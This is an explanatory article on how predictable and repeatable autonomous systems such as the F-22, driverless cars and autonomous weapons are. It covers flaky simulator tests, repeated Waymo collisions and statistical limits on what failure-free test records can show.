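# Predictability and Repeatability of Autonomous Systems, and the Limits of Testing Them

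## What do "predictable" and "repeatable" mean for an autonomous system?

Engineers look for predictability and repeatability when they test an autonomous system, a machine that works without a person directing each action. Predictability is the degree to which a person can say beforehand what the machine will do, either exactly or as a probability. Repeatability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when it is run again under the same conditions. The two properties often occur together, but neither proves the other. The difference matters for driverless cars, aircraft and weapons because the decision to put them into service rests largely on test results.

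A software failure in American fighter jets shows that a system's behavior can be repeatable without being predictable. In February 2007, a squadron of F-22s left Hawaii for Okinawa, Japan, on the aircraft's first overseas deployment, and their computers failed at the international date line. Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force general, described the failure in a CNN interview that appears in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*. The jets lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications, and the pilots could not reset them. The jets followed their tankers back to Hawaii. Engineers took about 48 hours to fix what Shepperd called an error in a couple of lines of code, out of millions.

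Some details remain uncertain. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) says there were eight jets, while FlightGlobal reported twelve. The Air Force acknowledged a problem with the navigation software but would not confirm that the date line was the cause. *Raptors arrive at Kadena*, an Air Force notice by Johnson, dates the problem to 11 February. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggested that the trigger was the jump in longitude at the line, from 179.99 degrees west to 180 degrees east, not the change of date.

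The failure repeated from jet to jet because the jets were of one type and met the same input. For the same reason, the Air Force learned little more from eight failures than it would have from one. Yet nobody had predicted the failure. As Scharre points out, anyone could have anticipated the date line, but the testers had not found out how the software would react to it. The squadron had recently taken its jets to Alaska, but that trip does not normally cross the line, so a good record on such trips gave no warning. An F-22 is not an autonomous aircraft, and its pilots could follow a tanker home when the software failed. A driverless car also depends on its software, but it has no human operator aboard to take over.

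### The basic terms

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, carries out a task without a person directing each action. Scharre, who uses a similar definition, counts toasters and thermostats as well as aircraft autopilots. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all the driving of a vehicle under the stated conditions for which the developer designed it. Engineers call these conditions, which include roads, speeds and weather, the operational design domain. For example, a developer might limit a driverless taxi to moderate speeds on the streets of one city when there is no snow.

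The operational profile is how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. Two taxi fleets with the same operational design domain can have different profiles if one mostly carries commuters and the other picks up passengers outside bars at closing time. A scenario describes a traffic situation and how it unfolds over time, and testers use it as a test case. An example is a child running out from behind a parked van while the car approaches at 25 miles an hour.

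A system is deterministic if the same inputs and starting state always produce the same behaviour. Repeatability is a property of the test rather than the system, so even a deterministic system can give different results in what looks like the same test if its inputs vary in ways the tester does not control or notice.

People use the word "predictability" in several senses. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) tie it to answering the question "what will an AI system do?" at the moment of deployment, so an explanation given after an accident does not count. Their definition covers both right and wrong behaviour, which means a predictable system need not be a good one. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that sorts complaints into departments and always picks a wrong one.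 Its accuracy is zero, but anyone can predict with certainty that its next answer will be wrong.

In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, which concerns what it will do in a particular circumstance. It also distinguishes a narrow sense of predictability, knowing the process by which the system works, from a broad sense, knowing the outcome of using it. For example, a landmine may be very reliable, and it works by a simple process in which enough weight sets it off. But the person who buries it does not know who will step on it, or when.

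The table compares the F-22s and the landmine with two everyday illustrations. The braking figures are invented.

| Example | Does the same test give the same result? | Can a person foresee the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| F-22 software at the date line | Yes, it failed in jet after jet | Nobody did |
| Landmine (ICRC) | Yes, enough weight always sets it off | The process, yes; the victim and the time, no |
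| Car that stops for a test dummy in about 97 runs out of 100 | Not in every run | The rate, yes; the next run, no |
| Simple thermostat | Yes | Yes |

The braking car's behavior is predictable as a rate over many runs, but it isn't repeatable from one run to the next. The rate may be enough for an insurer, but a pedestrian stepping out in front of the car is more concerned with what the car will do that time.

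### Predictable to whom, and from what information?

Systems with the same success rate can also differ in how predictable they are. Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of their journeys. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger who knows the route or the weather can tell fairly well which trips to avoid. The failures of two others follow no simple pattern in either winding roads or fog. Zhou and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, people should prefer the more predictable system.

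They turn this into a quantity. A forecaster states, before each journey, the probability *p* that it will succeed. Afterwards the outcome *v* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. One standard penalty is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *v*)², which is zero for a perfect forecaster. The unpredictability of the system is then the lowest average penalty that any forecaster in some permitted group can reach:

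unpredictability = minimum, over permitted forecasters, of the average of (*p* − *v*)²

Suppose that each journey either succeeds or fails, and that a forecaster knows only the overall success rate, 0.625. The best forecast is then 0.625 for every journey, and the average penalty, measured as squared error, is 0.625 × 0.375² + 0.375 × 0.625², or about 0.23. Now suppose that the car fails on every winding road and succeeds on all others. A forecaster with a map can predict every outcome, so the penalty falls to zero even though the car has not changed. If outcomes are partly random, extra information cannot reduce the penalty that far. For example, if a journey still has a 70% chance of success given complete information, the average penalty cannot fall below 0.21.

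Predictability depends on the machine, its surroundings, who is predicting and what they know, so a manufacturer cannot give a single figure for it. As the ICRC notes, a system that works predictably in one environment may stop doing so when that environment changes. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), concludes that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable.

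### Scharre's argument, and the UN institute's distinction

Scharre argues that a complex autonomous system may be predictable and safe under most conditions, even if its individual actions are not known in advance. Scharre therefore rejects the common claim that such systems are simply "unpredictable". People hand over a task like driving precisely because they cannot say beforehand when a car will have to stop or turn in a crowded street. According to Scharre, however, nobody can verify the system's behaviour under all conditions, so the operator does not know exactly which conditions are safe.

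Part of the reason is errors in the code. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of those rates would leave some 2,000 errors. NASA did reduce the errors in its space shuttle code to zero, but that code had only about 500,000 lines, and teams of engineers worked on it by hand. Faults can also arise when parts that each work correctly interact badly, or when the software interacts with its surroundings in a way no tester tried. There are far too many possible interactions to test them all.

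More capable software can cope with a wider range of situations, but its added complexity makes it harder for a person to tell where its limits are. How much that matters depends on how much damage the system could do before someone stopped it.

Others make stronger claims. Spazian and colleagues describe autonomous weapons as "inherently unpredictable", and the ICRC holds that all autonomous systems are unpredictable to a degree because their environment triggers them. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds because the ICRC and Scharre are asking different questions. The ICRC asks whether the user can foresee the particular outcome, such as which radar a weapon will strike and who is standing nearby. Scharre asks whether the behaviour will stay within what the operator intended, which a system can do even when the user cannot foresee the particular outcome.

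Scharre's phrase "most operating conditions" leaves unclear how the conditions are counted. Crossing the 180th meridian has practically zero weight in the operational profile of an F-22 on training flights over Virginia, but it is certain on a flight from Hawaii to Okinawa. Predictability in most conditions is therefore reassuring only to someone who knows which conditions the system will meet.

Holland Michel (2020), in the UNIDIR study *The Black Box, Unlocked*, separates technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is the degree to which a system carries out its task as consistently as it did in testing or earlier use. Operational predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate what the system will do once it is in use. A fleet of self-driving taxis could have the same crash rate every month, and so be technically predictable, even if nobody could say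 where a given car will next brake. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a study of weapons that circle over an area before they strike, draw on Holland Michel to say that operational unpredictability increases with the complexity of the task, the complexity of the environment and the number of systems interacting.

This distinction differs from the ICRC's. Narrow predictability is knowledge of a mechanism, which an engineer can have even for a machine that often breaks down. Technical predictability depends on track record, so a system can have it even if nobody understands its mechanism. Scharre's worry applies to both of Holland Michel's categories, because when a system reaches an unknown limit, its performance departs from the test record and its next action becomes hard to anticipate. Testing bears most directly on technical predictability. A long series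 of good results can support a claim about the failure rate in similar use, but nobody can use it to list the actions a car will take on a particular day.

### Who needs the prediction

Hardly anyone needs such a list. Zhou and colleagues observe that a passenger only needs to know whether the car will arrive safely, not every steering movement it will make. People in different roles need to predict different things.

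The developer has to know what kinds of situations the system will fail in, early enough to fix the fault or keep the system out of those situations. Ordinary testing provides only part of this knowledge. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research organisation, holds that testing cannot cover every decision an autonomous system could face, and therefore wants a different way to assure developers, operators and commanders.

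An operator, such as a company running a taxi fleet, must decide whether its cars can go out in tonight's fog. For Scharre, effective control requires the operator to predict how the system will behave in the environment where it is used, including the conditions under which it will fail. The operator must also be able to step in when something goes wrong. These two abilities are connected, because a person at the wheel is a poor safeguard if they cannot tell in time when to take over. Zhou and colleagues think that relying on such a person can even make matters worse.

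A regulator needs to foresee how much harm whole fleets will cause. The University of York describes the regulator's aim as setting a threshold of acceptable risk. In a field such as nuclear energy, the simplest way to do that is to demand near-certainty, with operators verifying every change under all conditions. This approach is harder to apply to autonomous systems. After an accident, a court may ask the narrower question of whether anyone could have foreseen that particular harm. Zhou and colleagues would count the harm as foreseeable if someone could have foreseen it by any conceivable diligent method, whether or not the developer had used that method.

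Other people on the road also need to predict what the car will do, though they did not choose the system and have read nothing about its limits. A cyclist at a junction has a second or two to judge whether the car will give way, and relies on long experience of human drivers. A car could have an injury rate that looks excellent to a regulator and still repeatedly do things that cyclists and other drivers don't expect, such as braking where no human would.

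### The inference from test to use

Much of this foresight rests on one inference: the system did well in these tests, so it will do well in use. The conclusion can only ever be a probability. The ICRC points out that testers cannot try every possible input, or even know what percentage of the possible outputs they have seen. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, warns that performance in the field will not always match performance in testing. For the inference to hold even as an estimate, several conditions have to be true:

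1. The tests measured the right thing, so that a pass means behaviour people would accept on the road.
2. The result was not luck. The same tests, run again, would give roughly the same score.
3. There were enough tests to reveal failures that are rare but still too frequent to accept.
4. The tests contained the kinds of situation that occur in use, in something like the proportions of the operational profile. IDA considers those proportions likely to be unknown for autonomous systems.
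5. Where a closed track or a simulation stood in for the road, it reproduced the features of the road that affect the system's behaviour.
6. The system in use is the one that passed, with the same software and sensors in the same working order.
7. The surroundings have not changed in a way that matters. This includes deliberate interference: the ICRC cites research in which small stickers on a stop sign made image-recognition software read it as a speed limit.
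8. The developer did not tune the system to the particular tests, and counted the failures along with the passes.

Past performance can fail to predict a system's behavior when even one condition for relying on it is unmet. The F-22 software failed over the Pacific at a longitude where no earlier test had shown what it would do. Nobody has reported that those jets differed from the ones that had flown well until then, or that the earlier success was luck.

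## Why can the same test give different results?

The F-22 software failed the same way in jet after jet. Driving software is often less consistent. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulated traffic scene 20 times on an unchanged version of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. A stationary car blocked the test car's way, and another car was waiting at a red light. In 16 runs, the test car stopped well behind the waiting car and avoided a crash. In the other four, it pulled up alongside the waiting car, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit it.

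Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has deliberately changed anything. The results can differ because the order of the program's instructions, the data, and the moment the data arrive can all vary between runs. The individual instructions are still deterministic, so a chip that adds the same two numbers gets the same sum every time.

### Where the variation comes from

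A driving system does many jobs at once, such as reading the cameras, tracking other cars and planning a path. It usually has more jobs than processor cores, so the operating system keeps switching the cores between them. Which job runs next depends partly on what else the computer is doing, and the choice between jobs of equal priority may be arbitrary. If one job reads a number that another job writes, it gets the old number or the new one depending on which job runs first.

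The timing of messages between parts of the system can also change the result. In Apollo, separate modules work out where the car is, what is around it and how other road users will move. Each runs at its own pace and posts its results to a shared channel. When a new prediction arrives, the planning module computes a path from the latest message it has received from each of the other modules. Huai and colleagues found that this planner is deterministic, since the same inputs always gave the same path. In a live simulation, however, a message could arrive slightly earlier or later than in the previous run, and the planner then worked from different inputs.

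Even the result of simple addition can depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. For example, a computer that keeps three digits can get two different answers for the sum of 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many cores, and the order in which it combines their results may vary from run to run. Neural networks consist largely of such sums. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) stress in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that rounding doesn't cause variation by itself. The same program on the same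 hardware, adding in the same order, will make the same rounding errors every time.

Some software makes random choices on purpose because it has too many options to check them all. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) studied a lift controller made by Orona. The controller uses a genetic algorithm to decide which lift should answer each call. The algorithm randomly mixes and alters candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. The simulated building was deterministic, but the same passengers could get different lifts on different runs. A self-driving car can also behave differently between runs if its planner samples candidate paths at random.

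Sensor noise can also make results differ. A real camera never records exactly the same picture twice, even from a parked car, because the light flickers and the sensor's electronics add small errors. Engineers on a test track can reduce this noise but can't eliminate it.

### From milliseconds to a different manoeuvre

Most of these differences are too small to matter on their own, but they grow because a driving system works in a closed loop. It acts on what it senses, and its actions change what it senses next.

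Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Its planner runs ten times a second and starts the turn only if the nearest oncoming car is at least 40 metres away. The oncoming car is travelling at 15 metres a second, so it covers 1.5 metres between planning cycles. In one run, the message giving its latest distance, 39.2 metres, arrives a millisecond before the planner runs, so the car waits. In another run, the message arrives a millisecond too late, so the planner uses the previous distance, 40.7 metres, and the car turns. The runs then diverge. The oncoming driver brakes only in the second, the cameras film different scenes, and every later decision is based on different data.

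The delay mattered only because the gap was close to 40 metres. If the oncoming car had been 80 metres away, the test car would have turned in both runs. So flaky results should be most common in tight situations, which are also the ones testers most want to know about.

*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) describes a test that had four different results. The test car met a red car coming the other way at a four-way stop. In one run, the test car got through safely. In another it hit the red car, and in a third neither car could move. In a fourth, the test car got stuck and held up traffic, then pushed on and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. The researchers suspect that slight differences in the cars' positions caused these different results.

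### How often simulators disagree with themselves

The same test can give different results even in a simulator, which should be the easiest place to repeat a test because it has no weather or sensor noise unless someone adds them. CARLA, the free driving simulator in which the red car appeared, runs on Unreal Engine, which is software for making video games. Game engines are designed more for smooth pictures than for exact repetition. Many of them base the length of each step of simulated time on how long the computer took to draw the previous frame, so a slow frame changes the simulated physics.

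Chance and colleagues removed that problem by fixing the time step at 0.05 seconds. They ran six encounters at a T-junction in CARLA 1,000 times each. The cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints, with no driving system involved, so any variation came from the simulator or the computer running it. They also gave the computer other work, up to about 95% of its capacity, and logged the position of every car and pedestrian every tenth of a second.

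The researchers had set a limit of 1 centimetre on deviation, because testers have to be able to tell a collision from a near miss. Pedestrians on their own stayed within a trillionth of a metre. Cars deviated much more. The largest standard deviation from the average path was 3 centimetres for two cars that passed without touching, 31 centimetres for two cars that collided, and 59 centimetres in a scene where a car hit a pedestrian. In that scene, a second car that had hit nobody also began to stray about five seconds after the collision. When the researchers kept the load at or below 75% and ignored everything after a collision, the deviation stayed just under 1 centimetre in all six encounters.

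An earlier trial by the same group is more worrying for anyone who wants to certify a simulator as repeatable. Of 1,000 runs, 997 were practically identical and three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of missing all three.

A few centimetres need not change a verdict. To find out how often the verdict does change, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, combined CARLA and another simulator, BeamNG, with four driving systems in five different setups. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four setups and 100 for the slowest, and ran every test ten times, which came to 41,000 simulations. They called a test "hard flaky" if it both passed and failed. They called it "soft flaky" if a measured quantity, such as the smallest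 distance to another car, varied from run to run. For measurements *f*₁ to *f*₁₀ and a pass mark *t*:

soft flakiness = max(*f*₁, …, *f*₁₀) − min(*f*₁, …, *f*₁₀)

hard flakiness = at least one *f* is above *t* and at least one is not

Across the setups, 4% to 68% of tests showed notable soft flakiness, and 1% to 74% were hard flaky. The setup with the lowest rate tested only whether the car stayed in its lane on a road with no other traffic. This fits the explanation above, since a car on an empty road faces few close decisions. A driving system that used a single neural network to turn sensor data into steering and braking was considerably flakier than one made of separate modules.

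Some of the variation has causes other than the driving software. In one of Amini and colleagues' examples, the car avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in the next, and both runs looked realistic. In another, the car drove normally in one run, but in the next it became unstable for no apparent reason, left the road and crashed into a building. A team that blames its driving software for such a crash could spend days looking for a nonexistent fault.

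Osikowicz and colleagues cut the routes of a standard CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each and ran each scenario ten times with TransFuser++, a driving system whose own randomness they could control. The results differed between runs in 40 scenarios (31.3%), which is the source of the "about a third" figure that people quote for CARLA. The number of collisions with other vehicles varied most.

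That figure could overstate how common unreliable verdicts are, because the researchers counted two runs as different if the number of violations differed. A run with one collision and a run with two would make a scenario "potentially flaky" even though both are failures. In the flakiest scenario, a bug let the car drive through a street barrier in every run, and only the recorded number of collisions varied, from none to five. The figure could also be too low, because ten runs will miss many scenarios that go wrong only occasionally.

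In a larger follow-up study, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, the same team (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) used a newer version of CARLA and 220 short scenarios, each with one hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. This time 96 scenarios, or 43.6%, were flaky. The scenarios and the software versions had both changed, so the higher figure doesn't show that CARLA had become less repeatable.

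In the follow-up, the researchers also compared step-by-step records of everything the car sensed and did to find where runs began to differ. Pairs of runs diverged in all 220 scenarios, and in 217 of them the divergence began within the first three observations, about a tenth of a second into the run. The cause is therefore probably the way CARLA sets up the scene. Despite these differences, all ten runs produced the same violations in 124 of the scenarios, more than half.

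Two runs can get a low similarity score in this study even if they differ only slightly at each step. The researchers calculated the score by multiplying together the similarity of every observation and every action, where 1 means identical. In CARLA, the average score fell below 0.1 within 12 simulated seconds. But at 20 steps a second, 12 seconds contain 480 observations and actions, so an average similarity of 0.995 for each one would be enough to produce that score (0.995⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.09).

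Flakiness on this scale is avoidable, at least in a simpler simulator. MetaDrive, a lightweight alternative with no pedestrians or cyclists, produced no flaky scenarios out of 200 in the earlier study and three out of 1,000 in the later one.

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a lower figure for SDC-Scissor, a tool that uses machine learning to select simulation tests for self-driving cars. Between 1% and 5% of the test cases were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure, and the tool's developers discarded them from their data set. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed very few solutions other than discarding flaky tests. Discarding them keeps the data clean but may also remove the close calls.

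### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a car fails a certain scenario in 5% of runs. It will pass a single test 95% of the time, while a flawless car would always pass, so one pass is only weak evidence that a car is flawless. A tester who initially thought the two kinds of car equally likely should, after one pass, put the chance that the car is flawless at 1 ÷ (1 + 0.95), or about 51%.

More runs help, and the number needed is easy to derive. Let *p* be the chance of failure in each run, and assume that the runs are independent. The chance of passing one run is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is whatever remains:

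P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To make this at least *C*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be no greater than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms of both sides, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, gives:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.05 and *C* = 0.95, this is 2.996 ÷ 0.0513, or 58.4, so the tester needs 59 runs. For small failure rates, 3 ÷ *p* is a good approximation.

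Simulation time adds up quickly. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that its CARLA scenarios took about 13 minutes each on average. The last column below uses that figure and assumes that simulations run one at a time.

| Failure rate per run | Chance of seeing a failure in 10 runs | Runs for a 95% chance | Time at 13 minutes a run |
|---|---|---|---|
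| 50% | 99.9% | 5 | 1 hour |
| 20% | 89% | 14 | 3 hours |
| 5% | 40% | 59 | 13 hours |
| 1% | 10% | 299 | 65 hours |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 | 27 days |

These figures are for a single scenario, and a test suite may hold hundreds. A team can run many simulations in parallel, but the extra load from crowding them onto one machine may increase the variation, as it did in the Bristol group's experiments.

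Ten runs, the number that both the Amini and the Osikowicz studies used, would miss a 5% failure more often than not. And 59 passes in a row don't prove that the scenario is safe. They show that a failure rate of 5% or more would probably have revealed itself by then. (Failure rates per mile of real driving raise further problems.)

If a developer changes the code after a crash and the scenario then passes, the change may not be the reason. In the Apollo scene with the red light, the old code would have passed a single rerun about 80% of the time. Huai and colleagues measured how often collisions recur in 6,158 scenarios produced by eight test generators. In the first run, 658 scenarios ended in a collision. Each of nine reruns reproduced between 564 and 598 of those collisions, but only 471 of the 658, or 72%, recurred in all nine.

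### What the remedies give up

**Fixed seeds.** Simulators and planners usually get their random numbers from an algorithm that starts with a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Fixing the seed makes deliberate randomness repeatable but removes variety from the tests. Some simulators randomly drop weak points from a laser scan, or let simulated drivers choose among actions, because real sensors and drivers vary. Under one fixed seed, a driver who gives way will give way in every run. If nothing else varies, 59 runs with that seed are one run repeated 59 times, and the formula above no longer applies. It is better to use many seeds and record each one, so that a failure can be repeated. Seeds do not control the order in which parallel jobs run.

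In **lock-step execution**, the simulator stops its clock at every step until the driving software has answered, so a message can't arrive late just because the computer was busy. This doesn't guarantee repeatability, since Chance and colleagues got their 59-centimetre deviation with CARLA in its synchronous mode, which works this way. Lock-step can also hide dangerous delays. If the planner takes an extra 0.3 seconds on a busy real street, a car doing 15 metres a second travels 4.5 metres in the meantime. In lock-step, the simulation pauses until the planner finishes, so a planner that is sometimes too slow could pass every test of this kind.

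Developers can record a run and play it back. *ISS-Scenario* (Li, Qin and Widdershoven, 2024) describes a testing tool for CARLA that saves a log of each test so that developers can replay the ones that went wrong. Huai's team reran only the planner. They used the messages recorded during a simulation to work out what inputs the planner had received at each moment, then fed it those inputs again. This reproduced nearly 225,000 of some 231,000 planned paths exactly, while rerunning the whole simulation reproduced about 1,100 on average. Replaying the planner's inputs also reproduced the faulty plan behind each of the 658 collisions.

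However, a log is fixed, so the other cars in it can't react to the new software. Suppose that in a recorded drive the car behind kept its distance, and that the new software brakes two seconds earlier than the old software did. The recorded car follows its old path and runs into the test car, although a real driver might have braked. A replay can also make the new software look safer than it is, for example if the test car hesitates and the recorded driver still gives way when a real driver would not have. A replay is therefore reliable only up to the point where the new software does something different. Replaying the planner's inputs has the same limit. It can show that a corrected planner no longer produces the faulty path, but not whether the new path would have led to a safe outcome. It also can't detect faults in the cameras or the steering.

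**Repeating a test** measures the variation without removing it, but takes time. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest checking a simulator with at least 30 random scenarios, running each ten times, and adding runs if the results vary a lot. With five-minute runs, the minimum takes about 25 hours. Amini and colleagues tried to save time by training a classifier to predict from a single run whether a test was flaky. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tests that are flaky with the share of flaky tests found, was between 82% and 96% in three setups. A team could use such a classifier to decide which tests to repeat, though it would miss some flaky ones.

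Another option is to run each test in more than one simulator and look for failures on which they agree, as *Simulator Ensembles* proposes. This filters out some crashes caused by one simulator's quirks. It could also filter out a real fault that only one simulator is detailed enough to show, and agreement between simulators doesn't prove that any of them matches real driving.

Valle and colleagues suggest a way to make repeated runs faster once someone has found a failure. They start from delta debugging, a method that removes pieces of a failing test and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. For example, it might reduce a day of lift traffic, with thousands of passengers, to the few calls that cause a bad decision. The ordinary method runs each shorter version only once, so with a flaky failure it can discard the piece that causes the failure. The researchers instead repeated the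 runs and compared the failures statistically, with shortcuts to save time. When they tried this on the Orona lifts and a small wheeled robot, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. They think this is because the cuts removed events that added irrelevant randomness.

If a shortened test raised a failure rate from 5% to 50%, a developer would need five runs instead of 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. The developer would still need the long version to estimate how often the fault occurs in the original scenario, because the new rate doesn't measure that.

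### When every car makes the same mistake

Engineers want repeatable tests, but repeatable behaviour also means that many cars running the same software can make the same mistake. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards, with the pickup at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the two trucks were persistently out of line with each other.

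The taxis made the same mistake even though their inputs can't have been identical, since they met the pickup at different moments and in different places. Small timing differences can change the outcome when a decision is close, but here the software misjudged the whole situation, so a few milliseconds either way would probably not have helped. If a human driver had misjudged the pickup, the next driver might well have avoided it, but when a fleet shares a fault, every car that meets the same situation is at risk until someone changes the software.

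When vehicles share a software fault, the same update can at least fix all of them. Waymo began updating its fleet on 20 December and finished on 12 January. In February 2024 it recalled the earlier software, which had run on 444 vehicles.

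## What does a good driving record say about the next mile?

Waymo's taxis hit the same pickup twice in a few minutes, but nearly all of their other miles passed without a crash. Such a record is the most direct evidence of how a driving system performs, and statisticians can calculate how much it shows about future miles. The calculation is simplest when the software never changes and the streets, weather and traffic keep the same mix. Every mile then has the same small chance of failure, whatever happened in the miles before it. Real fleets update their software and move into new cities, so their records can support no stronger conclusions than this favourable case allows.

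### A record without failures

The formula for repeated simulator runs gives the number of runs a tester needs to expose a given failure rate, but it also works in reverse. After *n* trials without a failure, the tester picks a confidence level *C* and finds the failure rate *p* at which such a clean record would have had a chance of only 1 − *C*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*, so *p* = 1 − ⁿ√(1 − *C*)

This value is the confidence bound. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 1 − *C* chance of producing the clean record.

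*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives an example for a system that acts only on demand, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. If the system handles 4,602 demands without failing, a tester can claim with 99% confidence that its chance of failing on a demand is below 1 in 1,000. A system whose chance of failing was exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass all 4,602 with probability 0.999⁴⁶⁰², or almost exactly 1%. (Strictly, this formula requires 4,603 demands. A calculation that starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely requires one fewer, which would explain the figure.) The number of demands needed grows in proportion to the strictness of the bound, and *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives about 46,000 for a bound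 of 1 in 10,000.

When the British authorities were licensing the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the early 1990s, the target for its shutdown software was 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recount that the experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. After the plant was licensed, engineers ran a long series of realistic tests, and the results supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

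The bound holds only if the tester notices every failure and picks each kind of test case as often as it would arise in use. "99% confidence" means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 1% chance of such a good record. It does not mean that there is a 99% chance that this system meets the bound. To work out that chance, the tester also needs an estimate of how likely the system was to meet the bound before the tests.

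At 95% confidence there is a shortcut. Exposing a small failure rate in the simulator took about 3 ÷ *p* runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Turned round, this gives what statisticians call the rule of three:

bound on *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A fleet that has driven a million miles without a crash can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, fewer than three crashes per million miles.

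By the rule of three, the same clean record can be stronger evidence in one place than in another. Waymo's published crash figures for its driverless miles up to June 2026 include no crashes that caused a serious injury or death in three of its cities. The table compares the rule-of-three bound in each of these cities with Waymo's estimate of the rate for human drivers there.

| City | Driverless miles | Bound, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
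|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles the bound is far below the human rate. In Austin it is only just below, and at 97.5% confidence it would be about equal to the human rate. The Atlanta fleet has also had no serious crashes, but it has driven too few miles to show that its rate is lower than the human one. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have had a 15% chance of having none. Earlier in the year, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quoted a company statement that put the expected number in Atlanta at roughly 1.2, which would have given such a fleet about a 30% chance of having none.

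A clean record is much better evidence about the next mile than about the next million. Littlewood notes that after a system has run for some time without failing, one can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run for as long again. The argument is short. Let λ be the failure rate per mile, and suppose that at the start every value of λ seems equally plausible. The chance of driving *t* miles without failure is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging over the values of λ that remain plausible after *t*₀ clean miles gives:

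P(another *t* miles without failure) = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a million miles without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next mile is about one in a million. That should satisfy a passenger but not the company, because the chance of at least one failure in the next million miles is one in two.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems must be so reliable that no feasible amount of testing could show that they are. Civil aircraft are the usual example, because regulators want the most critical equipment to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this requirement is reasonable, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure when 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

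In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much testing it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order. They considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, or one failure per 10 billion hours on average. A laboratory running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. Ten copies would cut the wait to 114,000 years and 10,000 copies to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers rarely have more than ten. Even then, one failure would give only a crude estimate of the rate.

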